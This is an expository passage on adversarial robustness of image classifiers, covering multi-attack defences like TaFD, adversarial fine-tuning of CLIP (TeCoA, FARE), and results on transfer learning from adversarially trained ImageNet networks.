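TaFD avoids some of this conflict by sending different perturbations to different weights. A small classifier can learn to tell colour attacks from norm-limited ones because colour attacks make smooth changes across the picture, while norm-limited attacks make fine-grained changes. TaFD's scores show that one network can learn to resist several known attacks, but they give little evidence about how it would handle an unknown one. The test used only ten steps for the colour and spatial attacks, so stronger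 versions might lower the scores.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP can classify pictures from datasets it never trained on, by comparing its internal representation of a picture with its representations of written class names. Adversarial fine-tuning continues the training of its image encoder on perturbed pictures, usually from ImageNet. One such method, TeCoA, pulls each perturbed picture's representation towards the text for the correct class. Another, FARE, needs no labels. It trains a new encoder φ to represent the perturbed picture as the original encoder φ₀ represented the clean one:

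minimise the average of [ maximum over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ]

Encoders trained in these ways also resist small perturbations on datasets other than ImageNet, but they classify clean pictures from those datasets less accurately than the original CLIP. FARE is designed to limit this drop in accuracy by keeping the new encoder's outputs close to those of the original.

Such a test uses new photographs but the same kind of perturbations as in training. The gain therefore shows that resistance to attack carries over to a new dataset, but it doesn't show whether the model is more accurate on difficult, unaltered photographs. To measure that accuracy, researchers have to compare clean accuracy on sets such as ImageNet-A before and after fine-tuning.

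### Retraining for a new task

"Transfer" has a third meaning in this literature, and it produces the most favourable results for adversarial training. In transfer learning, people take a network trained on one task and retrain it for another, usually because they have few labelled images for the new task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared adversarially trained and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 new classification tasks. In one version, they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its last internal layer. In the other, they retrained every parameter. These are some of the results, averaged over ten runs:

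| New task | Linear classifier: robust | Linear classifier: ordinary | Full retraining: robust | Full retraining: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 44.2% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 81.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 60.1% | 89.2% | 86.2% |
| Caltech-101 | 92.5% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 94.9% |
| Flowers | 92.1% | 91.8% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

With full retraining, the robust networks were clearly better than ordinary ones on eight of the 12 tasks and indistinguishable from them on the other four. Their advantage was much smaller than with a frozen network, where they beat ordinary networks by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 points on CIFAR-100.

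The robust networks did this despite lower accuracy on ImageNet, which usually predicts worse transfer learning. Salman and colleagues suggest that higher ImageNet accuracy helps at a fixed budget and more robustness helps at a fixed accuracy, and that these two effects work against each other. They also had to choose the budget separately for each task. The best ℓ2 budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks. Image size may explain the difference. Enlarging a 32-by-32 picture turns each pixel into a block, which moves the classes further apart, so insensitivity to small changes does less harm. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to that size before enlarging them, the differences between tasks largely disappeared.

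These results do not show that robustness to perturbations carries over to new kinds of images. The network was retrained on labelled examples of the new images and tested on images from the same source. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet test a classifier on images unlike those it was trained on. The comparison measures only clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the retrained network still resists attacks.

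Moayeri and colleagues' Waterbirds test also used transfer learning, adding a new last layer to a frozen adversarially trained network. The new layer could use the features from networks trained with ℓ2 attacks, but it depended more on the water or land behind the bird.
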